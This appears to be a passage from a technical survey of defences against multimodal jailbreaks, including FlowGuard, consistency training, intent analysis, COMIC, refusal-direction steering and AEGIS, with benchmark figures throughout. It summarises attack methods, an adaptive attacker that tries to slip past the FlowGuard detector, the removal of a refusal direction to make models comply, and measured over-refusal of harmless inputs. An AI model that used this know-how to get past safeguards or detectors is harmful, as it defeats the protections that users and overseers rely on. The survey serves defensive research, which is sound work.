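### FlowGuard: comparing the parts with the whole

Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, do this with a detector called FlowGuard. It runs the protected model three times: on the text alone, on the image with a neutral prompt such as "Describe this image", and on the text and image together. Each time it records only the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible first tokens, or word fragments, of its answer. This gives three distributions, P<sub>text</sub>, P<sub>image</sub> and P<sub>both</sub>, from which FlowGuard computes four numbers:

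- U<sub>v</sub> = D(P<sub>both</sub> ‖ P<sub>text</sub>), which is large when adding the image changes the model's reaction to the text.
- U<sub>t</sub> = D(P<sub>both</sub> ‖ P<sub>image</sub>), which is large when adding the text changes its reaction to the image.
- R = 1 − JSD(P<sub>text</sub> ‖ P<sub>image</sub>), which is close to 1 when the text and the image produce similar reactions separately.
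- S = ½(H(P<sub>text</sub>) + H(P<sub>image</sub>)) − H(P<sub>both</sub>), which is positive when combining the two makes the model more certain.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution predicts another. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a symmetric version of it that runs from 0 to 1. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For example, suppose the text alone leaves two equally likely first tokens, an entropy of 1 bit, and the image alone leaves four, an entropy of 2 bits. The average is 1.5 bits. If the text and image together leave only one token, S is 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. If they leave four, S is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the model is less certain with both inputs than it was on average with each alone.

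Yeon and colleagues computed these numbers for 10,000 ordinary questions about images and used them to train an anomaly detector, which needs no examples of attacks. The detector repeatedly splits the data at random and flags any input that takes unusually few splits to separate from the rest.

They compared FlowGuard with other defences, including CIDER, ECSO and the guard model Llama Guard 4. The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B on requests from MM-SafetyBench. Each range covers three attacks.

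| Attack | No defence | CIDER | ECSO | Llama Guard 4 | FlowGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 38% | 33% | 10% | 6% | 3% |
| In the text | 52–58% | 45–54% | 49–57% | 6–9% | 9–14% |
| In the image | 51–84% | 11–16% | 7–10% | 4–12% | 6–7% |
| In both | 87–96% | 22–24% | 12–14% | 9–20% | 8–9% |

CIDER and ECSO worked well against attacks in the image but barely helped against attacks in the text. The same happened on Qwen2.5-VL, where some text-only attacks still succeeded 46–58% of the time. This is expected for CIDER because it looks for altered images. ECSO's self-check examines the model's answer, so it might have done better, but Yeon and colleagues limited that first answer to 32 tokens, and the harmful part may come later.

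FlowGuard's false positive rate was 2.4%. VizWiz is a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photos, which are often blurry. On this set, FlowGuard lowered the model's accuracy from 56% to 54%, while CIDER lowered it to 35%. Yeon and colleagues warn that a detector of this kind may still flag rare but legitimate inputs more often than common ones.

Their results also suggest that disagreement alone is a poor warning sign. They tested each of the four numbers separately on VLSU, a benchmark of image-text pairs by Palaskar and colleagues. S scored above 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. R, which measures agreement between the text and the image, scored about 0.32. This is below chance, so the unsafe pairs tended to look more normal than the safe ones when judged by agreement alone.

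It is less clear what S detects. The first token of an answer often shows whether the model is about to refuse, so FlowGuard may partly be detecting a refusal that the model would otherwise abandon. It may also react to anything unlike the ordinary questions in its training data. FlowGuard cut the success rate of direct VLSU requests from 37% to 3%, which is encouraging for jointly harmful inputs. But few of the unsafe pairs in VLSU combine a safe text with a safe image, so the result is weak evidence about cases like the rooftop photo.

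Yeon and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows how FlowGuard works and tries to keep the four numbers close to normal. The table gives the attack success rate before FlowGuard blocks anything and the average anomaly score. FlowGuard flags any score above 0.5.

| Weight on looking normal | Attack success rate | Average anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5% | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 88.2% | 0.76 |
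| 1 | 42.1% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 6.8% | 0.48 |

They conclude that an attacker can succeed or stay hidden, but not both. The averages don't quite establish this, because some individual attacks at a weight of 1 may score below 0.5 and still succeed, and the table includes no weights between 1 and 10.

### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. A check with a recall of 90% catches 90 of them. If it also flags 2% of the 99,900 harmless requests, it raises 1,998 false alarms. Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms, or about 4%, are real.

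| Check | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 2% false positives | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| JailGuard's rates on images (88%, 21%) | 88 | about 20,600 | 0.4% |
| 80% recall, 0.1% false positives | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| Two checks in a row, each 90% and 2%, with independent errors | 81 | 40 | 67% |

In JailGuard's own test, 74% of the alarms were for actual attacks, because 40% of the inputs were attacks. If 1 in 1,000 inputs were an attack, the same system would raise more than 200 false alarms for each attack it caught.

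A stricter threshold reduces false positives. FlowGuard's strictest setting had a false positive rate of only 0.1%, but it raised the average attack success rate from 8.2% to 14.8%. Sending every flagged request to a second check also reduces false positives, though the last row of the table is optimistic because a harmless request that one check flags is likely to be flagged by the other.

The acceptable share of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. If staff review every alarm, 22 false alarms per attack may be too many. If the system refuses each flagged request, about 2% of honest requests fail. If it only asks the user what they mean, false alarms do much less harm.

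Comparisons also take extra computing power. Judging both a recording and its transcript requires transcribing the recording and running the model at least one extra time. JailGuard needs eight answers and took eight to nine times as long as an unprotected model in Xu and colleagues' tests. FlowGuard runs the model three times but stops at the first token, which took 1.3 seconds per request. CIDER added about one second in its designers' tests but took 8.5 seconds in Yeon and colleagues' version, which used a different denoiser.

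Using a computationally heavy comparison only as the second check keeps the average amount of computation down. If the comparison took eight runs of the model for each of the 2,088 flagged requests in the example, it would add an average of 0.17 runs per request across all requests. But it could not catch the 10 attacks that the first check had missed.

### Training a model to be consistent

A model that has learned to treat every form of a request alike doesn't need a check that compares those forms while it runs. Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this using only typed prompts (*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, 2025). They wrapped harmful requests in text that might persuade a model to comply, such as a role-play. They kept the pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one, leaving 830 to 1,330 examples, depending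 on the model.

One method trained the model to respond to the wrapped prompt with the answer it had just given to the plain one. The other trained its internal activations to match, by minimising the average over layers l and token positions t of

‖h<sub>l,t</sub>(wrapped prompt) − h<sub>l,t</sub>(plain prompt)‖²

where h is the vector of activations, and the vector for the plain prompt comes from the model as it was before training.

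Training on answers cut the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one set of harmful requests. Averaged over two sets, the rate was 5.7% after training on answers and 38.1% after training on activations. However, the model trained on answers responded to only 75.5% of harmless prompts that looked suspicious, compared with 88.3% for the model trained on activations. Irpan and colleagues expect adding such prompts to the training data would reduce these refusals.

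The answer method could extend to other modalities with little change. A developer would train the model to respond to a spoken request as it does to the typed one. The activation method would be harder to adapt, because it compares activations only over the text that both prompts end with, and a recording shares almost no tokens with its transcript.

Neither method teaches a model to recognise new dangers. Irpan and colleagues point out that if a model answers the plain request harmfully, consistency training can make it answer every version of that request harmfully. They avoided this by using only requests that the model already refused. A jointly harmful input has no obvious plain version whose answer the model could copy, since its text alone is harmless.

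Ordinary safety training only partly carries over between modalities. Pan and colleagues trained MiniCPM-o-2.6, an open model, on typed safety examples. Its C-ASR fell from 16% to 6% on text, but only from 62% to 40% when the request appeared as words in an image. Training on examples with images cut the rate for words in an image to 14%, but it was still 25% for requests that combined an image with speech.

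The closest multimodal version of consistency training comes from Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCap*. Their model learns to write a caption for an image before it answers the user's question. During training, a text-only model answers the same question from the caption alone. The caption then earns the reward

R = g × u

where u is a score from 0 to 5 for how much the caption describes. The other factor, g, is 1 if the two answers agree on whether the situation is safe and 0 if they don't.

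Training raised average safety scores by 3.7 to 19.0 points across four models, compared with the same models writing captions without this training. Part of this gain offsets a drop caused by the captions. Before training, writing a caption first lowered the average safety score of Qwen3.5-4B from 57.0 to 50.4 and that of Qwen3.5-2B from 51.2 to 42.0.

The reward also counts two answers as agreeing when neither detects a risk, provided that neither gives unsafe advice. Suppose the model describes the rooftop photo as a person looking out over a city at dusk, in enough detail to score 4. Both answers to "I want to fly" recommend a flying school, so g is 1 and the caption's reward is 4. If the caption also mentions that the person is outside the railing, the text-only model detects the danger. But if the model being trained still recommends a flying school, g is 0 and the better caption gets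 no reward. Ma and colleagues add a separate reward for safe and useful answers, which can correct this only if the judge scoring the answer detects that the person is in danger.

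## Can a system work out what is being asked before it answers?

Intent recognition means stating what a user is trying to obtain before deciding whether to answer. Converting an input to text recovers its words, and comparing modalities can expose uneven treatment, but a system can do both without working out what the user wants. If it identified the user's purpose first, it could give the same verdict to every version of a request whose purpose it recognised, and it might also catch inputs that are harmful in combination. Researchers first tried the idea on typed prompts, where attackers were hiding harmful questions inside role-play and fiction.

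### Asking the model for the intent

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, presented a method that needs no training. It calls the model twice:

1. The model receives the user's prompt and an instruction to identify its essential intention, with attention to safety, ethics and legality.
2. The model receives that exchange and an instruction to keep the intention in mind and answer in line with safety policy.

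The second instruction doesn't spell out the policy, because Zhang and colleagues found that doing so took more computation and helped little. Across eight models of the time, Intention Analysis cut the average attack success rate from about 51% to 2%. Most models stayed about as helpful as before, but two scored lower on a test that compares answers to ordinary requests with a reference model's. Llama 3's score fell from 79% to 70%, and DeepSeek's from 86% to 79%.

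One objection is that the stated intention may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by replacing correct intentions with a placeholder or random words. The attack success rate rose, but on one set of attacks it stayed below 10% even when none of the intentions was correct. They present this as robustness to errors. It also suggests that much of the benefit comes from something other than knowing the intention, since random words contain no information about the request. The safety reminder in the second call may be enough to make a model more careful, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the format of the exchange matters too.

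A correct statement of the intention doesn't guarantee a safe answer either. Among models that identified the intention nearly every time, the share of harmful answers ranged from 0.3% for Vicuna-7B to 19.3% for MPT-30B. MPT-30B often stated what the user wanted and then provided it. Wei and colleagues' results suggested a similar failure to act on a verdict when requests are encoded.

### Training a model to state the intent first

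*Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) found that Intention Analysis often missed the harm in a disguised request, especially when an attacker could try many versions. The paper's alternative, Intent-FT, trains the model to find that harm.

The training data starts with 100 plain harmful requests, each paired with a disguised version. A stronger model receives both and writes out the steps from the disguised version to the plain one, followed by a safe response. The model in training receives only the disguised version and learns to produce the steps and the response. Another 500 examples teach it to state the intent of harmless requests and then answer them. The stated intent never labels a request as harmful or harmless, because a wrong label could push the model into the wrong response. When in use, the system adds a marker to each prompt to make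 the model begin by stating the intent.

Yeo and colleagues tested Intent-FT on 100 harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates for the two strongest attacks, both of which repeatedly revise a prompt in search of one that works:

| Model | Attack | No defence | Intention Analysis | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 88% | 32% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adaptive Attack | 90% | 17% | 7% |
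| Qwen-2.5-7B | PAIR | 99% | 89% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Adaptive Attack | 99% | 92% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | PAIR | 98% | 60% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Adaptive Attack | 63% | 48% | 0% |

Intent-FT did better in every row, but attack success rates of 40% and 49% are still high. They probably also understate the problem. A language model scored each answer for harm from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. In the 49% case, the average score over all answers was 7.5, so the answers that scored below 10 must have averaged about 5.

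Training also seems to have made the models better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Intention Analysis made models refuse more often on 250 harmless requests containing alarming words, such as a question about how to "smash" an exam. But Llama and GPT-4.1-mini refused less often after Intent-FT than with no defence.

Yeo and colleagues also gave untrained models the statements of intent that the trained models had written. This blocked most of the attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini and many of those against Llama, but it helped Qwen less, probably because Qwen's original safety training was weaker. An accurate statement of intent can therefore help a model that didn't write it, if that model tends to refuse requests it recognises as harmful. But if a user phrases a harmful aim as a neutral one, even an accurate summary of the request may look harmless.

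### Adding images

A multimodal system has to infer the user's intent from the text and image together. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024) divides this work among four agents, each a multimodal model with its own instructions. One infers the intent from the typed question and another describes the image. A third judges whether the intent is safe in the situation shown, and the last either answers or warns the user. *SIA* follows a similar sequence: the model captions the image, infers the intent with the help of examples of how to reason about it, and then answers. Like other captioning defences, both can miss a danger that the description leaves out.

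Researchers disagree about how well models infer intent from images. *COIR* reports that multimodal models can already recognise harmful inputs and infer the true intent behind a question, so a defence only has to use this ability. But *Think in Safety* (2025) found that models identified harmful intent better when the researchers converted the whole input to text than when the models reasoned over an image and text together.

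*Mitigating Safety Context Amnesia in Multimodal Reasoning Models via Intent-Guided Safety Reasoning* (Dong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that could occur even when a model perceives the image correctly. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. When a harmful aim is hidden in an innocent-looking story, the model may notice the dangerous detail at first, but then concentrate on keeping the story coherent and stop applying its safety rules.

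Their defence handles the two tasks in separate stages and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The Perception Decoupler extracts objective evidence from the image and records it in a structured statement of intent. The Cognitive Arbiter then applies explicit safety rules to that statement before the model starts its answer. For the rooftop photo, the statement might record that a person is standing outside a railing and that the user wants to fly. If it left out the railing, the rules could not detect the danger.

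The abstract reports that this improves defence success rates by over 62% compared with unnamed baselines and largely preserves performance on ordinary tasks. The gain could be relative, such as a rise from 50% to 81%, which would leave 19% of attacks successful, or it could be 62 percentage points, such as a rise from 30% to 92%, which would leave 8%.

### COMIC: what should the model do, and to what?

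A request such as "Translate this" is incomplete until the system has identified what "this" refers to. In *COMIC*, Oaphy, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a gate that evaluates the operation and its target together before the model writes anything. The gate uses fixed rules along with existing tools that read text and find objects in images.

Suppose a user photographs the manual of a German washing machine and types "Translate step 3". COMIC would process the request in six steps, here with made-up scores:

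1. *Infer the operation.* Rules that look for verbs and common patterns identify the operation as "translate" and the target as a numbered step.
2. *Find candidate targets.* One tool locates the blocks of text in the photo, and another proposes regions such as icons and buttons. Each candidate gets a description, a position and a confidence score.
3. *Match the reference.* COMIC scores how well each candidate fits "step 3" and keeps the best five. The line numbered 3, about adding detergent, scores highest. A nearby warning about bleach is also among the five.
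4. *Judge each pair.* COMIC estimates the risk of applying the operation to each target. Translating the detergent line gets a risk of 0.02, and translating the bleach warning gets 0.10.
5. *Take the highest risk.* This is 0.10, even though the bleach warning is probably not what the user meant.
6. *Check the evidence.* COMIC combines the confidence of its tools, the number of candidates and the gap between the best match and its rivals into a quality score, q. The photo is sharp, so q is 0.9.

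The gate forwards the request only if

max<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> < τ<sub>s</sub> and q ≥ τ<sub>q</sub>

where p<sub>i</sub> is the risk for candidate i, and τ<sub>s</sub> and τ<sub>q</sub> are thresholds. With thresholds of 0.5 for risk and 0.6 for quality, the user gets the translation. If the photo were so blurred that two lines could be step 3, q might fall to 0.4. COMIC would then block the request, even though every candidate was harmless.

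Using the highest risk among the candidates protects against a harmful target that COMIC ranks second or third, but it also makes false alarms more likely. If each of five harmless candidates had an independent 2% chance of looking unsafe, COMIC would block almost 10% of harmless requests.

Oaphy and colleagues tested COMIC with four older models on 500 harmful requests from the FigStep benchmark, written as text in images, and on 150 attacks that were more varied. The undefended rates for the varied attacks can be calculated from the reductions the paper reports.

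| Model | FigStep: no defence | FigStep: COMIC | Varied attacks: no defence | Varied attacks: COMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 58.6% | near 0% | 56% | 2.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 14.7% | near 0% | 60% | 2.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 12.0% | near 0% | 67% | 2.9% |
| Qwen-VL | 24.0% | near 0% | 23% | 3.2% |

The paper reports near-zero rates of 0.08% to 0.11%, which is less than one request in 500, but doesn't explain how a fraction of a request could succeed. Oaphy and colleagues also removed images with unreadable text when the attack depended on that text. This makes the test easier for a gate that has to read the text, and Song and colleagues' results on degraded images suggest that such inputs matter.

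The only test of ordinary use was MM-Vet, a set of harmless questions about images. With COMIC, scores rose by 0.1 to 1.8 points for three models and from 20.0 to 24.9 for MiniGPT-4. But a gate that only forwards or blocks requests can't improve an answer. The rise for MiniGPT-4 must come from some other difference between the runs or their scoring, and a difference of that size could hide many wrongly blocked questions, so the results don't establish COMIC's false positive rate. COMIC added a small delay of 0.2 to 0.7 seconds per request.

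COMIC can judge only the targets that its tools find, and Oaphy and colleagues acknowledge that it struggles when several harmless regions are dangerous together. They leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work. COMIC works out what the user wants the model to do, but it doesn't try to infer why. In the rooftop case, "I want to fly" doesn't ask for an operation on any part of the photo, so COMIC would probably send the request to a simpler fallback check of the prompt and a caption.

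### Training on chains of reasoning

Sometimes the user's aim is harmless but following the answer would be dangerous. In an example from *When Safe Unimodal Inputs Collide* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a photo shows two cleaning products, and the text asks for help with the quantities to use. The products give off toxic gas when mixed. A model that calculates the quantities without first checking what the products are could poison the user, while one that checks first would warn them.

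Longer reasoning doesn't always make models safer. *Think in Safety* found that reasoning models were often easier to attack than the models they were built from, although long reasoning made them better at noticing unsafe intent on some tests. *Teach to Reason Safely* attributes part of the loss of safety to models relying less on the image as they reason, which makes them more likely to overlook a risk that depends on the image and text together.

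Cai and colleagues therefore train models on which reasoning steps to take. AI agents generated questions about safe photos in which the combination was dangerous, with a chain of reasoning for each, and people then revised them. This produced 4,779 examples. During training, the model starts from each step of a chain and tries different continuations until it has one that reaches the correct safe answer and one that doesn't. The loss for that step is

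J<sub>i</sub> = −k log σ(log p(good) − log p(bad))

where p is the probability that the model gives each continuation, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), and k sets the strength. With k = 1, the loss is 0.69 when both continuations are equally likely and 0.29 when the good one is three times as likely. Both start from the same point, so the comparison isolates the step at which the reasoning goes wrong. The total loss also includes ordinary training on the reference chains.

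Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved on all five outside benchmarks. Its attack success rate fell from 32% to 8% on SafeBench and from 75% to 42% on the difficult part of USBBench, where many dangerous combinations still got through. Its score on VLSBench rose from 20% to 67%. Three other training methods did less well with the same dataset, which suggests that comparing individual steps helped. Cai and colleagues report no tests of general ability, so the training could have made the model worse at ordinary tasks.

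### When the model writes its own safety lessons

*Safe in Its Own Words* reports that training a model on reasoning written by a different model can make it refuse too much. The paper first tested whether any of five instructions could make training unnecessary. One told the model to transcribe the text in the image, state what the full request was asking for, and decide whether answering could help someone cause harm. On about 100 harmful requests written in images, attacks still succeeded 22.9% of the time against R1-OneVision and 25.2% of the time against LLaVA-CoT, even with the best instruction.

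A similar instruction worked far better for Qwen3-VL in Song and colleagues' tests. The images were different, but the gap suggests that how well such an instruction works depends heavily on the model.

The training method, called Self-Guided Safety Alignment, has the model write its own examples in three calls. For an unsafe input x:

1. The model receives x with a warning that the request is harmful, and writes its initial reasoning, z<sub>0</sub>.
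2. It receives z<sub>0</sub> with a note that this reasoning doesn't consider safety adequately. It rewrites the reasoning to state the request, explain the possible harm and conclude that it should decline.
3. It receives the revised reasoning, ẑ, and writes a short refusal, ŷ, that explains the concern and offers a safe alternative.

In symbols, the last two calls draw ẑ from p(z | x, z<sub>0</sub>, g<sub>reason</sub>) and ŷ from p(y | x, ẑ, g<sub>decision</sub>), where each g is the instruction for that call. The model answers harmless inputs as usual. The researchers then fine-tune the same model on 4,055 examples, after which it no longer needs the extra calls or instructions.

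Attacks succeeded far less often when the calls were separate. LLaVA-CoT's attack success rate on FigStep was 2% after training on examples from the three calls, but 61.5% after training on examples from a single call that combined the two instructions. Guiding only the reasoning gave a rate of 44%, and guiding only the conclusion gave 29%. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar difference in a weaker text model, ChatGLM-6B, where the attack success rate under Intention Analysis was 6% with two calls and 39% with one.

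The next table compares the method with the *Think in Safety* approach of training on another model's reasoning, using the same inputs for both. The last column shows how often the model rejected harmless but deliberately tricky inputs, such as a basketball photo with the word "Shoot!!".

| Model | Training | Attack success rate | Harmless inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | None | 58.1% | 30.7% |
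| LLaVA-CoT | Another model's reasoning | 2.8% | 71.7% |
| LLaVA-CoT | Its own reasoning | 1.7% | 55.9% |
| R1-OneVision | None | 60.3% | 33.4% |
| R1-OneVision | Another model's reasoning | 1.3% | 69.5% |
| R1-OneVision | Its own reasoning | 2.6% | 58.7% |

The paper emphasises that training models on their own reasoning worked better than training them on another model's, but both kinds of training made the models much more likely to reject harmless inputs. On one of the two tests used for the last column, R1-OneVision's rejection rate rose from 3% to 48% after training on its own reasoning. The inputs are meant to look suspicious, and one test asks the model only whether they are safe, so these are not rates for everyday requests. Average accuracy on five ordinary benchmarks hardly changed.

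The training did not carry over equally well to every kind of harm. On another benchmark, BeaverTails-V, the share of harmful answers fell only from 62% to 30%. LLaVA-CoT also rejected more harmless inputs with images that warn against something dangerous, for example with a prohibition sign. It rejected 72% of them, up from 17% before training. The training may have taught the model to react to the dangerous object without recognising that the image warns against it.

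*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* proposes an alternative that needs no retraining. Its method, SafeThink, monitors the model's reasoning and inserts a brief reminder to think safely if the reasoning turns harmful. Reminders in the first few steps were enough. This fits the idea that reasoning models can still refuse but often don't.

### Does training teach caution or only its wording?

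*OOD-MMSafe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) presents a benchmark of 455 innocent questions that would be dangerous to answer plainly in the situation shown in an image. A system could recognise the user's intent perfectly and still miss the danger. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model failed to identify the hazard when given the original question, a version that stated a malicious aim, and the original question with a written safety policy for that type of hazard.

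| Model | Original question | Malicious version | Original with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.7 | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.5 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| Doubao 1.6 | 61.5 | 6.8 | 24.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 67.5 | 8.1 | 16.7 |

The models rarely missed a hazard when the user announced a bad intention, so they could usually perceive what was in the image. The improvement with a policy suggests they could often work out the consequences too, but didn't do so unprompted. However, the policy also gave them a hint by covering the relevant category of hazard, which a deployed system wouldn't know in advance. Wen and colleagues selected questions that leading models had failed, so the first column overstates how often models miss hazards in general. More reasoning didn't necessarily help. A version of Gemini 3 Pro that reasoned before answering missed 40.9% of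 the hazards, compared with 29.7% for the standard version.

Wen and colleagues then tested preference training, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. In an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, it reduced missed hazards by 39 percentage points on the malicious versions of the questions but by only 14 on the originals. Qwen3-VL-4B got worse. It missed 67.5% of the hazards before training, 69.0% after training on one dataset, and 78.7% after training on another.

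To see what Qwen3-VL-4B had learned from preference training, the researchers looked at the tokens whose probabilities had changed most. Punctuation made up 56.1% of them. When the researchers gave the model a safety policy instead of training it, the changes fell more on content words, such as the names of things. They conclude that preference training had taught the model the format of a safe answer more than the reasons for it.

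The count of punctuation marks is weak evidence by itself, because a model that learns to add a warning may also change where its sentences end, and the count can't distinguish a change in style from one in substance. The rise in missed hazards makes the conclusion more convincing, at least for this model and these datasets. It doesn't show that the training by Cai and colleagues has the same fault, because their method rewards reasoning steps that lead to a safe answer. Self-Guided Safety Alignment may be more prone to this fault, since its refusals all begin with one of ten stock openings and its results on prohibition signs look like caution without understanding.

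Wen and colleagues' answer is a training method called CASPO, which teaches a model to respond without a policy as it would with one. For each token a<sub>t</sub> it computes

r<sub>t</sub> = log p(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>, C) − log p(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>)

where s<sub>t</sub> is the input and the answer so far, and C is the safety policy. If the word "railing" has a probability of 0.2 with the policy and 0.1 without it, r<sub>t</sub> is log 2, or about 0.69. CASPO also scores each complete answer, and it gives more of the credit for a good answer to tokens with a high r<sub>t</sub>. The word "railing" would therefore earn more credit than a comma that is equally likely with or without the policy.

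After this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 7.3% of the hazards, down from 82.6%, and Qwen3-VL-4B missed 5.7%, down from 67.5%. These results are partly due to the training data, which included 1,583 examples made by the same process as the benchmark. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scoring only complete answers reduced the rate to 10.3%, so the token scores added little. They made a larger difference for Qwen3-VL-4B, which still missed 28.0% without them.

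The benchmark from *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* is a more independent test, because other researchers built it. On this benchmark, the share of safe answers rose from 34% to 88% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 69% to 90% for Qwen3-VL-4B. The share of effective answers also rose, from 78% to 93% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 86% to 93% for Qwen3-VL-4B, which would be unlikely if the models had only learned to refuse more often.

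## Can a model's refusal signal for text be reused for other inputs?

Several of the defences so far add something extra, such as a caption or a second verdict. Another approach tries to trigger the computation behind the model's refusal of typed requests when a request arrives as a picture or a recording. This needs no converter and little extra computing power, and in its purest form it needs no collection of harmful images.

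### Computing a refusal direction

The method starts with typed requests that a model refused and others that it accepted. At a chosen layer, a researcher records the model's activations at the end of each request and averages them for each group. The refusal direction is the difference between the averages:

d = μ<sub>refused</sub> − μ<sub>accepted</sub>

Dividing d by its length gives d̂, which has the same direction and a length of 1.

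Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (5, 2) for refused requests and (1, 2) for accepted ones. Then d is (4, 0) and d̂ is (1, 0). A new request with activations (2, 7) has a component of 2 along the refusal direction. Adding d moves it to (6, 7), and removing that component moves it to (0, 7). The second activation stays at 7 in both cases because its average is the same for refused and accepted requests.

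In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) both removed and added the direction in text models. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but removing the direction at every layer made them comply much more often. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. The direction therefore helps cause refusals rather than just accompanying them.

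### MARS: steering images with a text direction

In June 2026, D'Incà and colleagues tested whether a direction computed from text also works for images and video. They used 100 harmful typed instructions and 100 ordinary ones. They then asked three models to caption safe and unsafe images, while changing the activations h at one layer to

h′ = h + α(h · d̂)d̂

where α sets the strength. This pushes each input further towards refusal or acceptance, whichever it already leans towards. At most layers the models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones, but at one layer Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of the safe ones. As noted earlier, even safe images lean towards refusal, so the change pushed nearly all of them the same way.

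Their method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), corrects for this with plain coloured images. These have no content, so their average activation, μ<sub>neutral</sub>, should capture what all images have in common. MARS then works in four steps:

1. *Centre the activations:* c = h − μ<sub>neutral</sub>
2. *Keep only a lean towards refusal:* s = max(0, c · d̂)d̂
3. *Set the strength:* α = r / ‖s‖, where r is the distance from c to the nearer of the two text averages
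4. *Steer:* h′ = h + αs

If the centred activations point away from refusal, s is zero and MARS changes nothing. Otherwise MARS applies a push of length r, however slightly the activations point towards refusal, because step 3 divides by the length of s. The second step therefore acts as an on-off switch, and a small error in centring can give a harmless image the full push. Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images without centring and 7.3% with it. Eight coloured images worked about as well as 128.

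MARS steers at a single layer and only for the first token of the answer, so it adds almost no delay. The table shows refusal rates without and with MARS, followed by accuracy on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images.

| Model | Unsafe images | Safe images | Video attacks | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 → 43.3% | 0.1 → 1.3% | Not tested | 39.8 → 39.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 → 68.1% | 0.1 → 7.3% | 28.8 → 69.2% | 50.1 → 50.1% |
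| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2 → 70.4% | 0.5 → 10.3% | 4.7 → 11.9% | 51.3 → 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 → 78.5% | 0.1 → 2.2% | 28.8 → 88.2% | 50.8 → 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 → 51.1% | 0.1 → 0.6% | 26.2 → 78.2% | 50.8 → 38.2% |

The gain of 59.4 points for Qwen3-VL on video attacks is impressive, since D'Incà and colleagues used no harmful videos to build MARS. But the same method barely helped InternVL 3.5 with video, despite working well with images. Perhaps coloured images reveal little about what InternVL 3.5's video inputs have in common.

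MARS left MMMU accuracy almost unchanged in four models, but Qwen3.5 lost 12.6 points, a quarter of its score. On a harder version of the test, it lost 11.1 points, nearly a third of its score. D'Incà and colleagues attribute this to "modest over-refusal". Yet the steered model refused only 0.6% of safe images when captioning, so a low refusal rate on one harmless task doesn't guarantee a small loss of accuracy on another.

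The captioning test's standard of success is also debatable, because refusing to describe a violent photo is not always right. A content moderator or a blind user may need the description. HADES, a set of harmful images, gives a clearer test. InternVL 3.5 refused 76.6% of HADES requests when the typed text stated the harm, but only 16.7% when the text was a neutral question about the activity in the image. MARS raised the refusal rate for the neutral questions to 88.3%.

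D'Incà and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Steering the first token may produce such a phrase without making the rest of the answer safe. A guard model classified only 79.8% of InternVL's steered answers on HADES as safe, so at least 8.5% contained a refusal phrase but were classified as unsafe.

### Audio models that register risk without refusing

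Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, looked for the point at which refusal fails in six open audio models. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier, or probe, to distinguish recordings that had obtained harmful answers from harmless recordings. They also measured the probability each layer gave to words that begin a refusal. In Qwen2-Audio, the probes worked increasingly well in the middle and late layers, while the probability of refusal words stayed near zero. They saw a similar pattern in the other five models and called it the "risk-to-refusal gap".

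Their defence, AEGIS, uses the first signal to produce the second. A small network f, the gate, reads the activations h at a middle layer and computes a risk score between 0 and 1:

g = σ(f(h))

where the logistic function σ keeps the score in that range. If g exceeds a threshold, AEGIS switches on small trained additions to the later layers, which change the activations there to

h + αgB(A(h))

A and B are small matrices learned from examples of refusals and ordinary answers. AEGIS increases α until the model shows signs of refusing.

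Liao and colleagues tested AEGIS on three collections of attacks. Averaged over all models and collections, the share of unsafe answers fell from 17.9% to 0.4% when training included examples from the collection under test, and to 2.6% when it did not. Some individual results were weaker than this average. For Voxtral Small, when training left out the collection under test, the share fell from 18.9% to 10.3% on altered recordings and from 22.8% to 13.2% on a mixture of other attacks.

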